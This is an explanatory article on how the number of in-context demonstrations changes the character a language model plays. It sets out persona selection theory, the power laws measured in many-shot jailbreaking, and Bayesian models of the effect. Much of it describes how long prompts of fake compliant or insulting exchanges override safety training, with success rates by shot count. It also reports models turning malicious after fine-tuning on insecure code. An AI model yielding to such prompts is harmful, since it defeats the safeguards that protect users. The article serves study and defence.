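# How the number of in-context demonstrations changes which character a language model plays

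## Characters, demonstrations and post-training

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. If a prompt contains a dozen exchanges in which an assistant answers rudely, the model's next answer is more likely to be rude, and a hundred exchanges have a stronger effect than a dozen. Researchers call each example exchange a demonstration, or shot, and write n for the number in the prompt. The effect grows with n so regularly that several groups have fitted curves to it, most often a power law. Companies train their chat assistants to keep to one friendly and helpful character, but a long run of contrary demonstrations can displace that character without any change to the model.

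### One model, many voices

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text, much of it from the public internet, and adjust the model's parameters so that it assigns more probability to the tokens that actually came next. To produce new text, a program draws one token from the model's distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

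The training text comes from many authors and includes novels, interviews, screenplays, news reports and arguments between strangers. What comes next in a passage depends a good deal on who is speaking, so a model that picks up the speaker's temperament and opinions from the first few lines will predict the rest better than a model that ignores them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) builds on this point by defining a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. The same person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but how they respond to each kind of situation stays constant.

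A persona, or character, in the ordinary sense is a consistent speaker with traits, beliefs and a manner of speaking, whose words the model produces. Some researchers use the term more loosely and count any behavioural tendency as a persona, including a single trait such as humour. The ordinary sense is the useful one for questions about demonstrations.

### Role-play and persona selection

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing a chatbot as playing a part. In the simplest kind of chatbot, a hidden opening text describes a character and gives some sample dialogue, and the model continues the text as that character plausibly would. Unlike an actor, who studies one role beforehand, the model starts from a whole distribution of characters that fit the text so far, and this distribution narrows as the text gets longer.

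On the role-play view, a language model never fully settles on a character. The game of twenty questions illustrates this. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes/no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because the model had never settled on one. Similarly, each exchange in a conversation makes some characters more probable and others less so. A conversation can therefore extend or overwrite the opening description, and a user can lead the chatbot into a part quite unlike the one its designers intended.

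Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, applied the idea to the assistants that companies release. They don't claim the idea is original, and they cite half a dozen predecessors. They use "the Assistant" to mean the character whose lines the model writes in a dialogue with a user. On their account, pretraining teaches the model a distribution over personas, and with it a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training, which is all training after pretraining, then works like evidence. Training the model to give answer y to input x shifts weight towards hypotheses under which the Assistant would say y and away from those under which it would say something else.

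Post-training still leaves a distribution over characters, and the prompt can shift it further. *The persona selection model* applies this idea to many-shot jailbreaking, in which someone fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. These examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything. Before post-training became standard, researchers turned base models into rudimentary assistants with demonstrations alone; Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 prompt that consisted of fourteen helpful conversations. Since demonstrations could produce the helpful character, it is less surprising that they can also produce a different one.

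Much of the evidence for persona selection comes from odd results in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of texts. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code also produced statements about wanting to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. The persona explanation is that someone who plants security holes unasked is probably malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more probable. In the comments under *The persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, one critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as easily, since most people who write insecure code are merely careless. The reply cited a model that learned archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. The critic conceded that this case was harder to explain away, but still wanted predictions made in advance.

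Some later work comes closer to that standard. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters could pass those characters' traits to the Assistant, although the stories contained no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activations of OLMo-3 7B, an open model with public checkpoints (versions saved at different stages of training). They averaged the activations over answers that showed a trait, then subtracted the average over answers that showed its opposite. Adding the resulting "persona vector" to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait. Usable vectors existed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from very early checkpoints still worked on the finished assistant. Post-training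 evidently did not erase those traits, as one would expect if it mainly selects among characters the model could already produce.

Post-training does more than select a character, however. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which the user was flipping a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. The model continued with the side that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, its base model gave each side about 50%, as a pure predictor would. Post-training had therefore changed how the model wrote the user's words as well as the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues accept that the strictest version of their view, on which fine-tuning is only conditioning on evidence, is probably too strong.

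### The stages of post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on a curated collection of prompts and good answers. This might pull the model's range of characters towards whoever wrote those answers. The breadth of the collection seems to matter. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew sixteen answers per prompt from successive Olmo 3 checkpoints and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. After SFT on reasoning text from only two teacher models, the model had lost 62% of the base model's diversity. A sister model whose SFT data came from more sources lost 38%.

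In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers that are then scored, usually by a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. This might make characters that raters dislike very improbable without removing them from the model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of data, a preferred and a rejected answer to one prompt, but no scoring model. It adjusts the parameters directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Because it trains against specific bad answers, it might make the particular characters who would give them less likely. That fits what Moskvoretskii and colleagues found when they applied their vectors after each training stage. SFT weakened only the impolite persona, and DPO weakened the evil and sycophantic ones.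 DPO can also help train a model to take on a character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used it as one step in training models to be historical figures such as Darwin, with the model's own out-of-character answers as the rejected ones.

Reasoning training teaches a model to write out its working before it answers. Developers do this with SFT on another model's reasoning, with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, or with both. Rewarding correct answers does little to constrain how the model writes, so this stage might leave the range of characters mostly unchanged. When Olmo's developers applied such reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the model kept 93% of its output diversity, by Karouzos and colleagues' measure. Reasoning training might also bring several characters into the working itself.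 *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) describes a small Qwen model rewarded only for accuracy. At training step 40 it reasoned in a single line, and by step 120 its reasoning contained two personas that referred to themselves as "we". In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter expected heavy reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant gradually, until it no longer resembled any character from pretraining.

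The two Olmo studies measured different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about where the narrowing happens. The largest loss of diversity came at SFT, and the clearest suppression of personas came at DPO. A model can give sixteen nearly identical answers to one question and still play a convincing pirate when prompted to. Neither measurement shows how many characters a model can still play or how much prompting each would take.

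### From demonstrations to numbers

Demonstrations are one way to apply that persuasion in measured amounts. They work through in-context learning, in which text in the prompt changes what the model predicts while its parameters stay fixed. In a familiar example, the prompt gives a few questions with answers that follow some pattern, and the model follows that pattern when it answers the next question.

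Demonstrations can lead a model to answer as a particular person. Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open assistant model, varying numbers of first-person questions and answers containing biographical facts about a historical character, but never the character's name. They then asked the model who it was, where it was born and similar questions. With two facts or fewer, it never answered as the character. It did so in 25% of answers with 10 facts and 50% with 32. These figures are averages over fifteen characters, and results varied widely between them. At the higher fact counts, famous characters reached 80–100% while obscure ones stayed at zero.

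Scoring free answers requires a judge, in this case another language model. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, needed no judge because they asked a yes/no question: "Is the following statement something you would say?" They used 1,000 statements per character, and some of the characters were harmless, such as one interested in music. Each character would answer Yes to half of its statements and No to the rest, so a model that only learned to repeat Yes would score no better than chance. The score comes directly from the model's probabilities for the tokens "Yes" and "No".

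A character who is bored by music would say Yes to the statement "I would rather sit in silence than listen to a song." Suppose that an assistant model, with no demonstrations in the prompt, gives Yes a probability of 0.25% and No 99.75% (invented figures). A demonstration would be an earlier exchange in which the assistant answers a similar question as the character would, for instance by saying No to "I look forward to concerts."

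Researchers rarely plot the raw probability, because a tenfold rise from 0.25% to 2.5% hardly shows on a percentage scale. One alternative is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives an answer. For Yes, at 0.25%, the NLL is −ln(0.0025), or about 6. A lower NLL means the answer is more likely, and an NLL of zero means it is certain.

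The other common scale is log-odds. The odds of Yes are its probability divided by the probability of No, here 0.0025/0.9975, or about 1 to 399. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, about −6. Log-odds of zero mean the two answers are equally likely, and positive values mean Yes is more likely.

| Probability of Yes | Log-odds of Yes | NLL of Yes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25% | −5.99 | 5.99 |
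| 5% | −2.94 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.05 |
| 99.75% | 5.99 | 0.003 |

When an answer is improbable, its NLL and log-odds are almost mirror images. They diverge around a probability of one half, after which the NLL flattens towards zero and the log-odds keep rising. The choice of scale therefore affects a curve's apparent shape. The power laws in this field mostly describe the NLL, while theories that treat the model's starting preference as a prior and the demonstrations as evidence use log-odds.

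If post-training settles a model into one character, the number of contrary demonstrations needed to displace that character is hard to interpret on its own. In the example, the demonstrations have to multiply the odds of Yes by about 400 before the bored character is as likely as the default one. One model might need ten demonstrations for this and another two hundred. The second model may have started further from the bored character, or it may respond less to each demonstration, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

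## The power law found in many-shot jailbreaking

A curve of a model's behavior across many demonstration counts can, at least in principle, separate the model's starting point from its response to each demonstration, which a single count can't do. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) drew such curves for five models from 2023 (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B). Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations had only just become possible, because over that year developers had lengthened the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million.

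### What the experiment measured

Each prompt was an invented dialogue in which an assistant behaved badly n times, followed by one more question for the real model to answer. Anil and colleagues used three test sets and ran most of their experiments on Claude 2.0.

The malicious requests were for four categories of content that AI companies' usage policies forbid. The personality questions were yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, from the same collection that Bigelow and colleagues later used. The insult set contained 568 harmless questions, on subjects such as Cantonese opera and buying a guitar, each paired with an insulting reply. These questions gave the model no reason to refuse, so only the manner of the answer could change.

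The researchers used Claude 2.0 to sort responses to the malicious requests into refusals and potentially harmful answers, giving it about a dozen hand-labelled examples. This classifier agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses. The table gives the share of Claude 2.0's answers that the classifier counted as harmful.

| Demonstrations | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated content | Violent or hateful |
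| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.39% | 0.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 4 | 0.39% | 0.39% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 16 | 5.86% | 1.95% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| 32 | 18.36% | 8.20% | 11.72% | 3.91% |
| 64 | 36.72% | 33.20% | 31.25% | 13.67% |
| 128 | 51.17% | 64.45% | 39.84% | 28.91% |
| 205 | 72.66% | 67.58% | 57.42% | 39.06% |

Every figure is a multiple of 1/256, so 0.39% probably stands for one answer in 256 or two in 512. Differences that small mean little because the classifier errs about 2% of the time. The rise in the deception column is clear from 16 demonstrations onwards, and it had not levelled off at 205 demonstrations, where the prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens long.

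The other two test sets needed fewer demonstrations. On the personality questions, all five models gave the psychopathic answer nearly 100% of the time by about 128 demonstrations. Claude 2.0 insulted the user in more than half of its replies after about 8 demonstrations, and in more than 90% after about 256.

A separate part of the team repeated the malicious-request test with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. That is lower than the rates for three of the four categories in the table, perhaps because some HarmBench categories have few distinct requests, which made the demonstrations less varied. Outsiders can't repeat the original measurements exactly because most of the data, code and models were proprietary. Anil and colleagues published their curves without error bars because they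 chose to use their computing resources to test more datasets instead.

### A likelihood at every shot count

Success rates are imprecise when success is rare. If a second demonstration raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, a few hundred sampled answers will almost certainly contain no harmful ones either before or after the change. The NLL still shows the change, because it is calculated from the probability the model assigns to a harmful answer that the researchers have already written.

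The NLL also takes little compute to measure, because the model predicts each token only from the tokens before it. In a prompt with 128 exchanges, the first answer has no demonstrations before it, the second has one, and the last has 127. A single run of the model over the whole prompt therefore gives an NLL for each of the 128 answers, each at a different shot count.

A curve from a single prompt is noisy because some answers are harder to predict than others. Anil and colleagues shuffled their exchanges into a list, took many overlapping stretches of it as prompts, and averaged the NLLs at each position. Because the stretches overlap, largely the same answers contribute to the average at every shot count. This makes the curve smoother but introduces some bias, which disappears with enough data.

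The answer to a yes/no personality question is essentially one token, while answers in the other test sets are paragraphs, for which the researchers summed the NLLs of all the tokens. The totals are on the order of 100 for an insulting reply and several hundred for an answer to a malicious request. The NLLs for the personality questions start around 10 or below and fall to small fractions of 1.

### The law and its terms

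On all three test sets, the average NLL followed the same formula:

NLL = C·n^(−α) + K

K is the floor, the NLL that would remain after unlimited demonstrations. C is the curve's height above that floor at one demonstration, since 1 raised to any power is 1. The exponent α sets how quickly the height above the floor shrinks. Each doubling of n multiplies it by 2^(−α), which is 0.71 if α is 0.5 and 0.84 if α is 0.25. Going from 1 to 2 demonstrations therefore shrinks it by the same proportion as going from 100 to 200, so early demonstrations lower the NLL more than later ones.

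If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives ln NLL = ln C − α·ln n, so the data fall on a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. If K is positive, the logarithm of the sum does not split up this way, and the curve flattens as it approaches the floor. An invented example with C = 6 and α = 0.5 shows the difference. Each probability is that of a single answer with the given NLL.

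| Demonstrations | NLL if K = 0 | Probability | NLL if K = 1 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.00 | 0.25% | 7.00 | 0.09% |
| 4 | 3.00 | 5% | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1.50 | 22% | 2.50 | 8% |
| 64 | 0.75 | 47% | 1.75 | 17% |
| 256 | 0.38 | 69% | 1.38 | 25% |

With an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, every fourfold increase in demonstrations halves the NLL. With a floor of 1, each fourfold increase reduces the NLL by a smaller fraction than the last, and the probability can never exceed 37%. A straight line through the first two points of that curve would give an exponent of 0.40, and a line through the last two would give 0.17. Both estimates are below the true exponent of 0.5, so overlooking the floor makes a model appear to learn more slowly than it does.

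A floor near zero is plausible for the personality questions but not for whole paragraphs. A model that has fully taken on a character can give almost all the probability to that character's answer, Yes or No. But even a model that has fully taken on an insulting character could word each insult in many ways, so the probability of any particular wording stays tiny.

### Why the success rate has a different shape

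The power law describes the NLL, not the percentage of harmful answers. In the example with no floor, the probability of the answer is e^(−NLL). Plotted against the logarithm of n, this probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly from 0.25%, then quickly, and then levelling off towards 100%. The curve is steepest at 36 demonstrations, where the NLL is 1 and the probability is 37%. The steep stretch comes from converting the NLL to a probability and doesn't reflect a change in the model, because the NLL falls by the same proportion with every doubling of n.

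The personality questions show the whole S-curve. The deception figures show the lower bend and steep middle, and the upper bend presumably lies beyond 205 demonstrations. Converting NLL to probability is only approximate, even for yes/no questions, because the law is fitted to an average of logarithms. If a model gives the target answer a probability near 1 on some questions and near 0 on others, the average NLL implies a lower probability than the model's true average.

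For longer answers, the share of inappropriate replies can rise steeply while the NLL per token falls only slightly. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) repeated the insult test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model released in 2024. (Panickssery also co-wrote the original study.) About 2% of the model's replies were inappropriate with no demonstrations, 42% with 4, and about 96% with 48. Over the same range, the logarithm of the NLL per token fell along a line with a slope of only −0.013, apparently per doubling of the demonstrations. This means the NLL per token fell by at most 15% in total, and the power-law exponent was no larger than about 0.04.

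A model can change its manner almost entirely while the likelihood of one particular insult hardly changes. Most of the tokens in an insulting reply are ordinary words, and demonstrations do little to make them more predictable. Ackerman and Panickssery fitted a straight line with no floor term, so this remaining uncertainty affected the slope, and their exponent is a poor measure of how readily the model becomes rude.

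### How many demonstrations a target takes

The law can also answer the practical question of how many demonstrations would bring the NLL down to some target L. With K = 0, solving C·n^(−α) = L for n gives

n = (C/L)^(1/α)

Doubling C multiplies the number of demonstrations by 2^(1/α). That is 4 times as many if α is 0.5 and 16 times as many if α is 0.25. For an answer to reach a probability of one half, its NLL has to fall to 0.69, and the formula then gives these counts:

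| | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C = 6 | 75 | 5,600 |
| C = 12 | 300 | 90,000 |

At 50 tokens an exchange, 90,000 demonstrations would take up 4.5 million tokens. A developer could therefore make a character unreachable in practice by raising C, if α is small and the context window is limited. But if α is above zero and there is no floor, some number of demonstrations will always be enough. If there is a floor K, L − K replaces L in the formula, and no number of demonstrations can bring the NLL to K or below.

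Anil and colleagues note that the required number of demonstrations grows exponentially with the intercept on the logarithmic plot, which is ln C. Adding 1 to the intercept multiplies C by about 2.7, and multiplies the number of demonstrations by about 7 if α is 0.5 and about 55 if α is 0.25. This is why they wanted to know whether training changes the intercept or the exponent. In their tests, post-training mostly raised the intercept and left the exponent alone.

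The formula is very sensitive to α, so predictions beyond the measured range call for caution. With C = 6, estimating α as 0.30 instead of 0.25 cuts the predicted count from 5,600 to 1,300. Ignoring a floor could easily cause an error of that size.

### What moves the exponent and what moves the intercept

The four categories of malicious requests had similar exponents, although their content had little in common. Model size affected the exponent more. Anil and colleagues ran the insult test on models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, and fitted a curve to each. Larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given likelihood. Larger models are generally better at picking up patterns from their prompts, and this apparently applies to insults too.

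An appendix to the same paper complicates this. Using an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, the researchers fitted a joint law for the number of demonstrations n and the number of parameters N:

NLL = C₁·(1 + n/n₀)^(−α₁) + C₂·(1 + N/N₀)^(−α₂)

In this law, the exponent for demonstrations, α₁, is the same for models of every size, and only the second term, which acts as a floor, changes with size. The joint law fit TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not the psychopathy questions. Whether the exponent depends on size may therefore vary by task. It may also depend partly on the formula, because a high floor and a low exponent would give a small model similar curves over a few dozen demonstrations.

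By contrast, changing the prompt format on the insult set moved the intercept substantially but left the slope about the same. Chat models learn during post-training to expect markers that label the user's text and the assistant's. Anil and colleagues swapped the two markers, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer", and each change produced this result. One explanation is that the format the model saw in training partly accounts for its initial reluctance but not for its ability to follow a pattern.

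The researchers also found a direction in the model's internal activations that separates the user's marker from the assistant's. They then replaced the markers with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange". Within the first few exchanges, the activations for the new words had lined up with the roles they stood for, so the model was in effect processing the text as an ordinary dialogue.

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, however, the slope became significantly flatter on three sets of harmful questions when Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the standard markers with invented ones. It stayed the same only on insults. They suspect that a model of this size has trouble working out what the new markers mean. If so, the finding that format changes only the intercept may hold only for models that can decipher the format quickly.

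The number of demonstrations alone does not determine which character the model plays, because other text in the prompt can matter more. With 205 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 61% of test questions. Adding 20 examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced this to 54%. Adding a short warning at the start and a reminder at the end, both telling the model that it could refuse anything that went against its principles, reduced it to 2%.

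### The same law on harmless tasks

The power law also applies to harmless tasks. Anil and colleagues gave the base model behind Claude 2.0 demonstrations from six ordinary question-answering tests, on subjects including logic, trivia and common sense. On each test, the NLL of the correct answer fell roughly as a power law in the number of demonstrations. Earlier work had found the same kind of decline in ordinary text, where each token becomes easier to predict as more text precedes it.

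The shared power law is weak evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is in-context learning applied to an unwelcome pattern, because many processes produce power laws, including a toy model of attention described in the paper itself. The researchers concluded that if jailbreaking and ordinary in-context learning do share a mechanism, it may be hard to stop a model from learning bad behaviour from its prompt without also making it worse at learning useful tasks.

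Power laws in context length have since become part of the wider study of how models improve with scale. *Context Scaling* (2026), a survey of that field, describes a formula by Montgomery and colleagues that predicts performance on three ordinary tasks. The formula multiplies three terms: a power law in training compute, a power law in prompt length, and a penalty for prompts that exceed the context window. Both power laws level off, and the prompt length at which the gains tail off differs by task.

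### The bounded power law

The simple law fails at the start of the curve. As n approaches zero, n^(−α) grows without limit, so the law predicts an infinite NLL for a model that has seen no demonstrations. A real model's NLL is finite because it assigns some small probability to the answer. On the psychopathy questions, the curve was flatter at first and settled onto a straight line only after enough demonstrations. This makes it hard to use C as a measure of the model's initial reluctance, because the law is inaccurate where that reluctance would show.

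Anil and colleagues therefore proposed a bounded power law:

NLL = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

With no demonstrations this equals C + K, so C is now the height of the model's initial NLL above the floor K. The curve starts to bend downwards at roughly n_c demonstrations. While n is much smaller than n_c, extra demonstrations change little. Once n is much larger, the 1 hardly matters and the curve becomes an ordinary power law with the same exponent. For instance, with C = 6, α = 0.5, n_c = 8 and K = 0, the NLL is 6 with no demonstrations, 4.2 with 8, 3 with 24 and 1.5 with 120.

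The bounded law fit the psychopathy data closely for models of four sizes, even at small n. The researchers acknowledged that this might only be because the law has an extra parameter to adjust.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested that worry in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sequences, measured how the probability of the right continuation rose with the number of examples, and fitted four formulas to the results. The formulas were the two power laws of Anil and colleagues, a logistic curve, and one that Arora's team derived from Bayes' theorem. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average probability, first for fits to the whole curve and then for predictions of the rest of the curve from fits to only the first 5% of the points.

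| Formula | Error, whole curve | Error, predicting from the first 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Bounded power law | 2.7% | 11.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% |

All four formulas fit a complete curve about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that any one of them is right. When used for prediction, the bounded law had nearly twice the error of the simple one. The beginning of a curve contains little information about where it will bend and how steeply it will fall afterwards, so the extra parameter can take almost any value. These were toy models, and the errors are in probabilities, whereas Anil and colleagues designed their laws for the NLL. Still, the bounded law seems better suited to describing a complete curve than to forecasting one from a few points.

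### Replications on newer models

Later replications have mostly used open models from 2024. Ackerman and Panickssery found the straight-line decline in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on all the data they tried, though they stopped at 48 demonstrations. With the invented markers in place of the standard ones, the slopes on their three sets of harmful questions were −0.022, −0.007 and −0.003. Like the slope of −0.013 for insults, these are slopes for the NLL of long answers with no allowance for a floor, which probably explains why they are so close to zero.

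Bigelow and colleagues repeated the personality test on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They tested 25 shot counts between 0 and 128, with 100 random sequences of demonstrations at each. The probability of the character's answer rose in the same S-shape, usually steepening near one half and leveling off within 128 demonstrations. Llama 3.1 70B began to match the character after only a few examples, well before the 8B version. This agrees with the finding that larger models respond faster, although a faster shift could equally come from a lower starting point. The models needed many more demonstrations to learn a harmless control task, scrambled sentiment labels for financial news, than to match any of the characters.

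Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the least regular results in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, which tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. They measured success rates on 50 clearly harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. In many of their tests, the rate rose early, fell as more demonstrations were added, and rose again near the end of the context window.

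Kim and colleagues also tested whether the number of demonstrations was the real cause. In most experiments each added demonstration also lengthens the prompt, so the two effects can't be separated. They varied the length of the exchanges so that 128 long, 512 medium or 2,048 short ones made prompts of the same length. The success rate followed the length of the prompt much more closely than the number of exchanges. In the Llama models, harmless exchanges raised the rate at least as much as harmful ones, which is hard to explain if the model is learning a character from the examples.

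This does not necessarily refute the power law. The prompts opened with an instruction as well as demonstrations, and the rise and fall was clearest when that instruction encouraged bad behaviour. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly refused until the prompt was close to its maximum length. The researchers also measured compliance rather than likelihood, and a model might comply because a very long prompt has weakened the effect of its training to refuse, without having taken on a new character.

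The personality questions are less exposed to this problem because their answers are split evenly between Yes and No, so a model can't score well just by agreeing. The questions are also short, which keeps the prompts far below the limits of a modern context window. For malicious requests, though, prompt length could explain some of the rise that Anil and colleagues measured. Separating the effect of length from that of the demonstrations would require a control that replaces some demonstrations with neutral text and keeps the prompt the same length.

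## Why demonstrations shift the model: Bayesian and attention-based explanations

A power law describes how quickly the NLL falls, but not why. Researchers have offered two kinds of explanation. In the Bayesian explanation, the model starts by assigning a probability to each character that might be speaking, and each demonstration is evidence that updates those probabilities. Other explanations are based on attention, which transformers (the neural networks behind most language models) use to combine information from different parts of the prompt. The difference matters in practice because the two kinds of explanation give different predictions for how many extra demonstrations it takes to bring out a character that post-training has made less likely.

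### Weighing two characters

Arora and colleagues assume that a model has a list of possible tasks, a prior probability for each task, and a fixed probability for any example under each task. Each task can stand for one character. The simplest list has two entries, the default assistant and another character, such as the one from earlier who is bored by music.

Let ρ be the prior probability of the bored character, so that the default assistant has 1 − ρ. Let p be the probability that the bored character would give a demonstrated answer, and q the probability that the default assistant would. If the demonstrations are independent and equally informative, the bored character would produce all n of them with probability pⁿ, and the default assistant with probability qⁿ. Bayes' theorem multiplies each of these by the character's prior and rescales the results to add up to one. The model's belief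 in the bored character after n demonstrations, called the posterior, is therefore

posterior = ρpⁿ / (ρpⁿ + (1 − ρ)qⁿ)

To predict the next answer, the model averages the two characters' probabilities, weighting each by its posterior. This puts one more factor of p or q into each term on top:

P(next answer) = (ρpⁿ⁺¹ + (1 − ρ)qⁿ⁺¹) / (ρpⁿ + (1 − ρ)qⁿ)

That is the Bayesian scaling law for two characters. It looks simpler in odds. Dividing one character's posterior by the other's cancels the denominator and leaves the prior odds, ρ/(1 − ρ), multiplied by (p/q)ⁿ. Taking logarithms gives

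log-odds = b + n·ln(p/q)

where b is the prior log-odds. Each demonstration adds the same amount, however many came before it.

Suppose the bored character gives the demonstrated answer 90% of the time and the default assistant gives it 10% of the time. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds in favor of the bored character by 9. The table shows two models, whose priors for the bored character are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

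| Demonstrations | Belief, prior 1 in 1,000 | Next answer | Belief, prior 1 in a million | Next answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 16% | 0.008% | 10% |
| 3 | 42% | 44% | 0.07% | 10% |
| 4 | 87% | 79% | 0.7% | 11% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 90% | 35% | 38% |
| 7 | 99.98% | 90% | 83% | 76% |

The belief passes one half just after the third demonstration in the first model and just after the sixth in the second. Making the character a thousand times less likely initially delays this by only about three demonstrations. If real models updated like this, lowering a character's prior would be a very weak defence.

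Under these assumptions, enough demonstrations will overcome any prior above zero. Wolf and colleagues (2023) proved a more general theorem: a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that a model has some chance of showing. They assumed that the model's output is a mixture of components, that the component with the behaviour has some weight, and that this component stays distinguishable from the rest however long the text gets. Without the last assumption, additional text could stop providing evidence. The theorem guarantees that a suitable prompt exists, but that prompt may not be a list of demonstrations.

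Real demonstrations differ from one another, and each may contain many tokens. Arora and colleagues account for this by multiplying n by a fitted efficiency coefficient, so that ten weak examples can count as one strong one. They checked some of the fitted values in small models that they had trained on equal shares of data from five artificial sources. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, matching the training data, and longer examples received higher efficiency coefficients.

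### Why ideal updating falls too fast

In the table, the probability of the next answer levels off at 90% because the bored character gives that answer only 90% of the time. The gap below 90% is (p − q) times the posterior of the default assistant. Once the bored character is much more probable than the default assistant, each further demonstration divides that posterior by about p/q. With the prior of 1 in 1,000, the gap is 0.106 after four demonstrations, 0.013 after five, 0.0015 after six and 0.00017 after seven.

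The NLL's height above its floor shrinks in the same proportion, so the NLL approaches the floor exponentially. Going from 8 to 16 demonstrations would divide this height by about 43 million under ideal updating with a ratio of 9, but by only 1.4 under a power law with an exponent of 0.5. On a plot with two logarithmic axes, the Bayesian curve bends downwards ever more steeply, while the curves that Anil and colleagues measured straighten out. An efficiency coefficient doesn't remove this mismatch, because it only rescales the number of demonstrations.

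There are at least two ways to reconcile this with the Bayesian idea. First, the published curves are averages over many questions, and some questions separate two characters much better than others. Suppose the NLL falls exponentially on every question but at different rates. The fast questions soon contribute almost nothing to the average, so it falls more and more slowly. If the rates follow a gamma distribution (a standard skewed distribution for positive quantities), the average is exactly the bounded power law C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α). A power law in the average therefore can't rule out exponential updating on individual questions, though curves for those questions could.

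The exponential also depends on the model choosing from a finite list of characters. Suppose a learner instead estimates how often this assistant gives the bored answer, starting with every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. After n bored answers in a row, Bayes' theorem gives another bored answer a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance of a different answer is 1/(n + 2), which is nearly a power law with an exponent of 1.

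This second learner also changes far more slowly. If it starts as though it had already seen one bored answer and 999 default ones, it too gives the bored answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, but it needs 998 demonstrations to reach one half. Both learners follow Bayes' theorem exactly. The second is slower because it has to outweigh its earlier experience answer by answer, whereas the first recognises a character it already knows.

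### Evidence that tapers off

Bigelow and colleagues keep the two characters and change how the evidence adds up. In the March 2026 version of their paper the law is

log-odds = b + γ·n^s

with s below 1. Here b is again the prior log-odds, the evidence rate γ sets how far the first demonstration moves the model, and the growth exponent s sets how fast the effect tapers off. With γ = 1 and s = 0.5, the first demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds, the tenth adds 0.16 and the hundredth adds 0.05.

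The derivation starts from an assumption used in research on how people learn rules, that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every example that contradicts it. In these experiments every demonstration fits the target character and contradicts the default one, so the evidence should grow in proportion to n, as in the two-character law above. Bigelow and colleagues then replace n with a total derived from the measured power law. If the NLL of the nth demonstration is A/n^α above its floor, this excess adds up to roughly A·n^(1−α)/(1 − α) over n demonstrations. Substituting this total for n gives s = 1 − α and γ = A/(1 − α).

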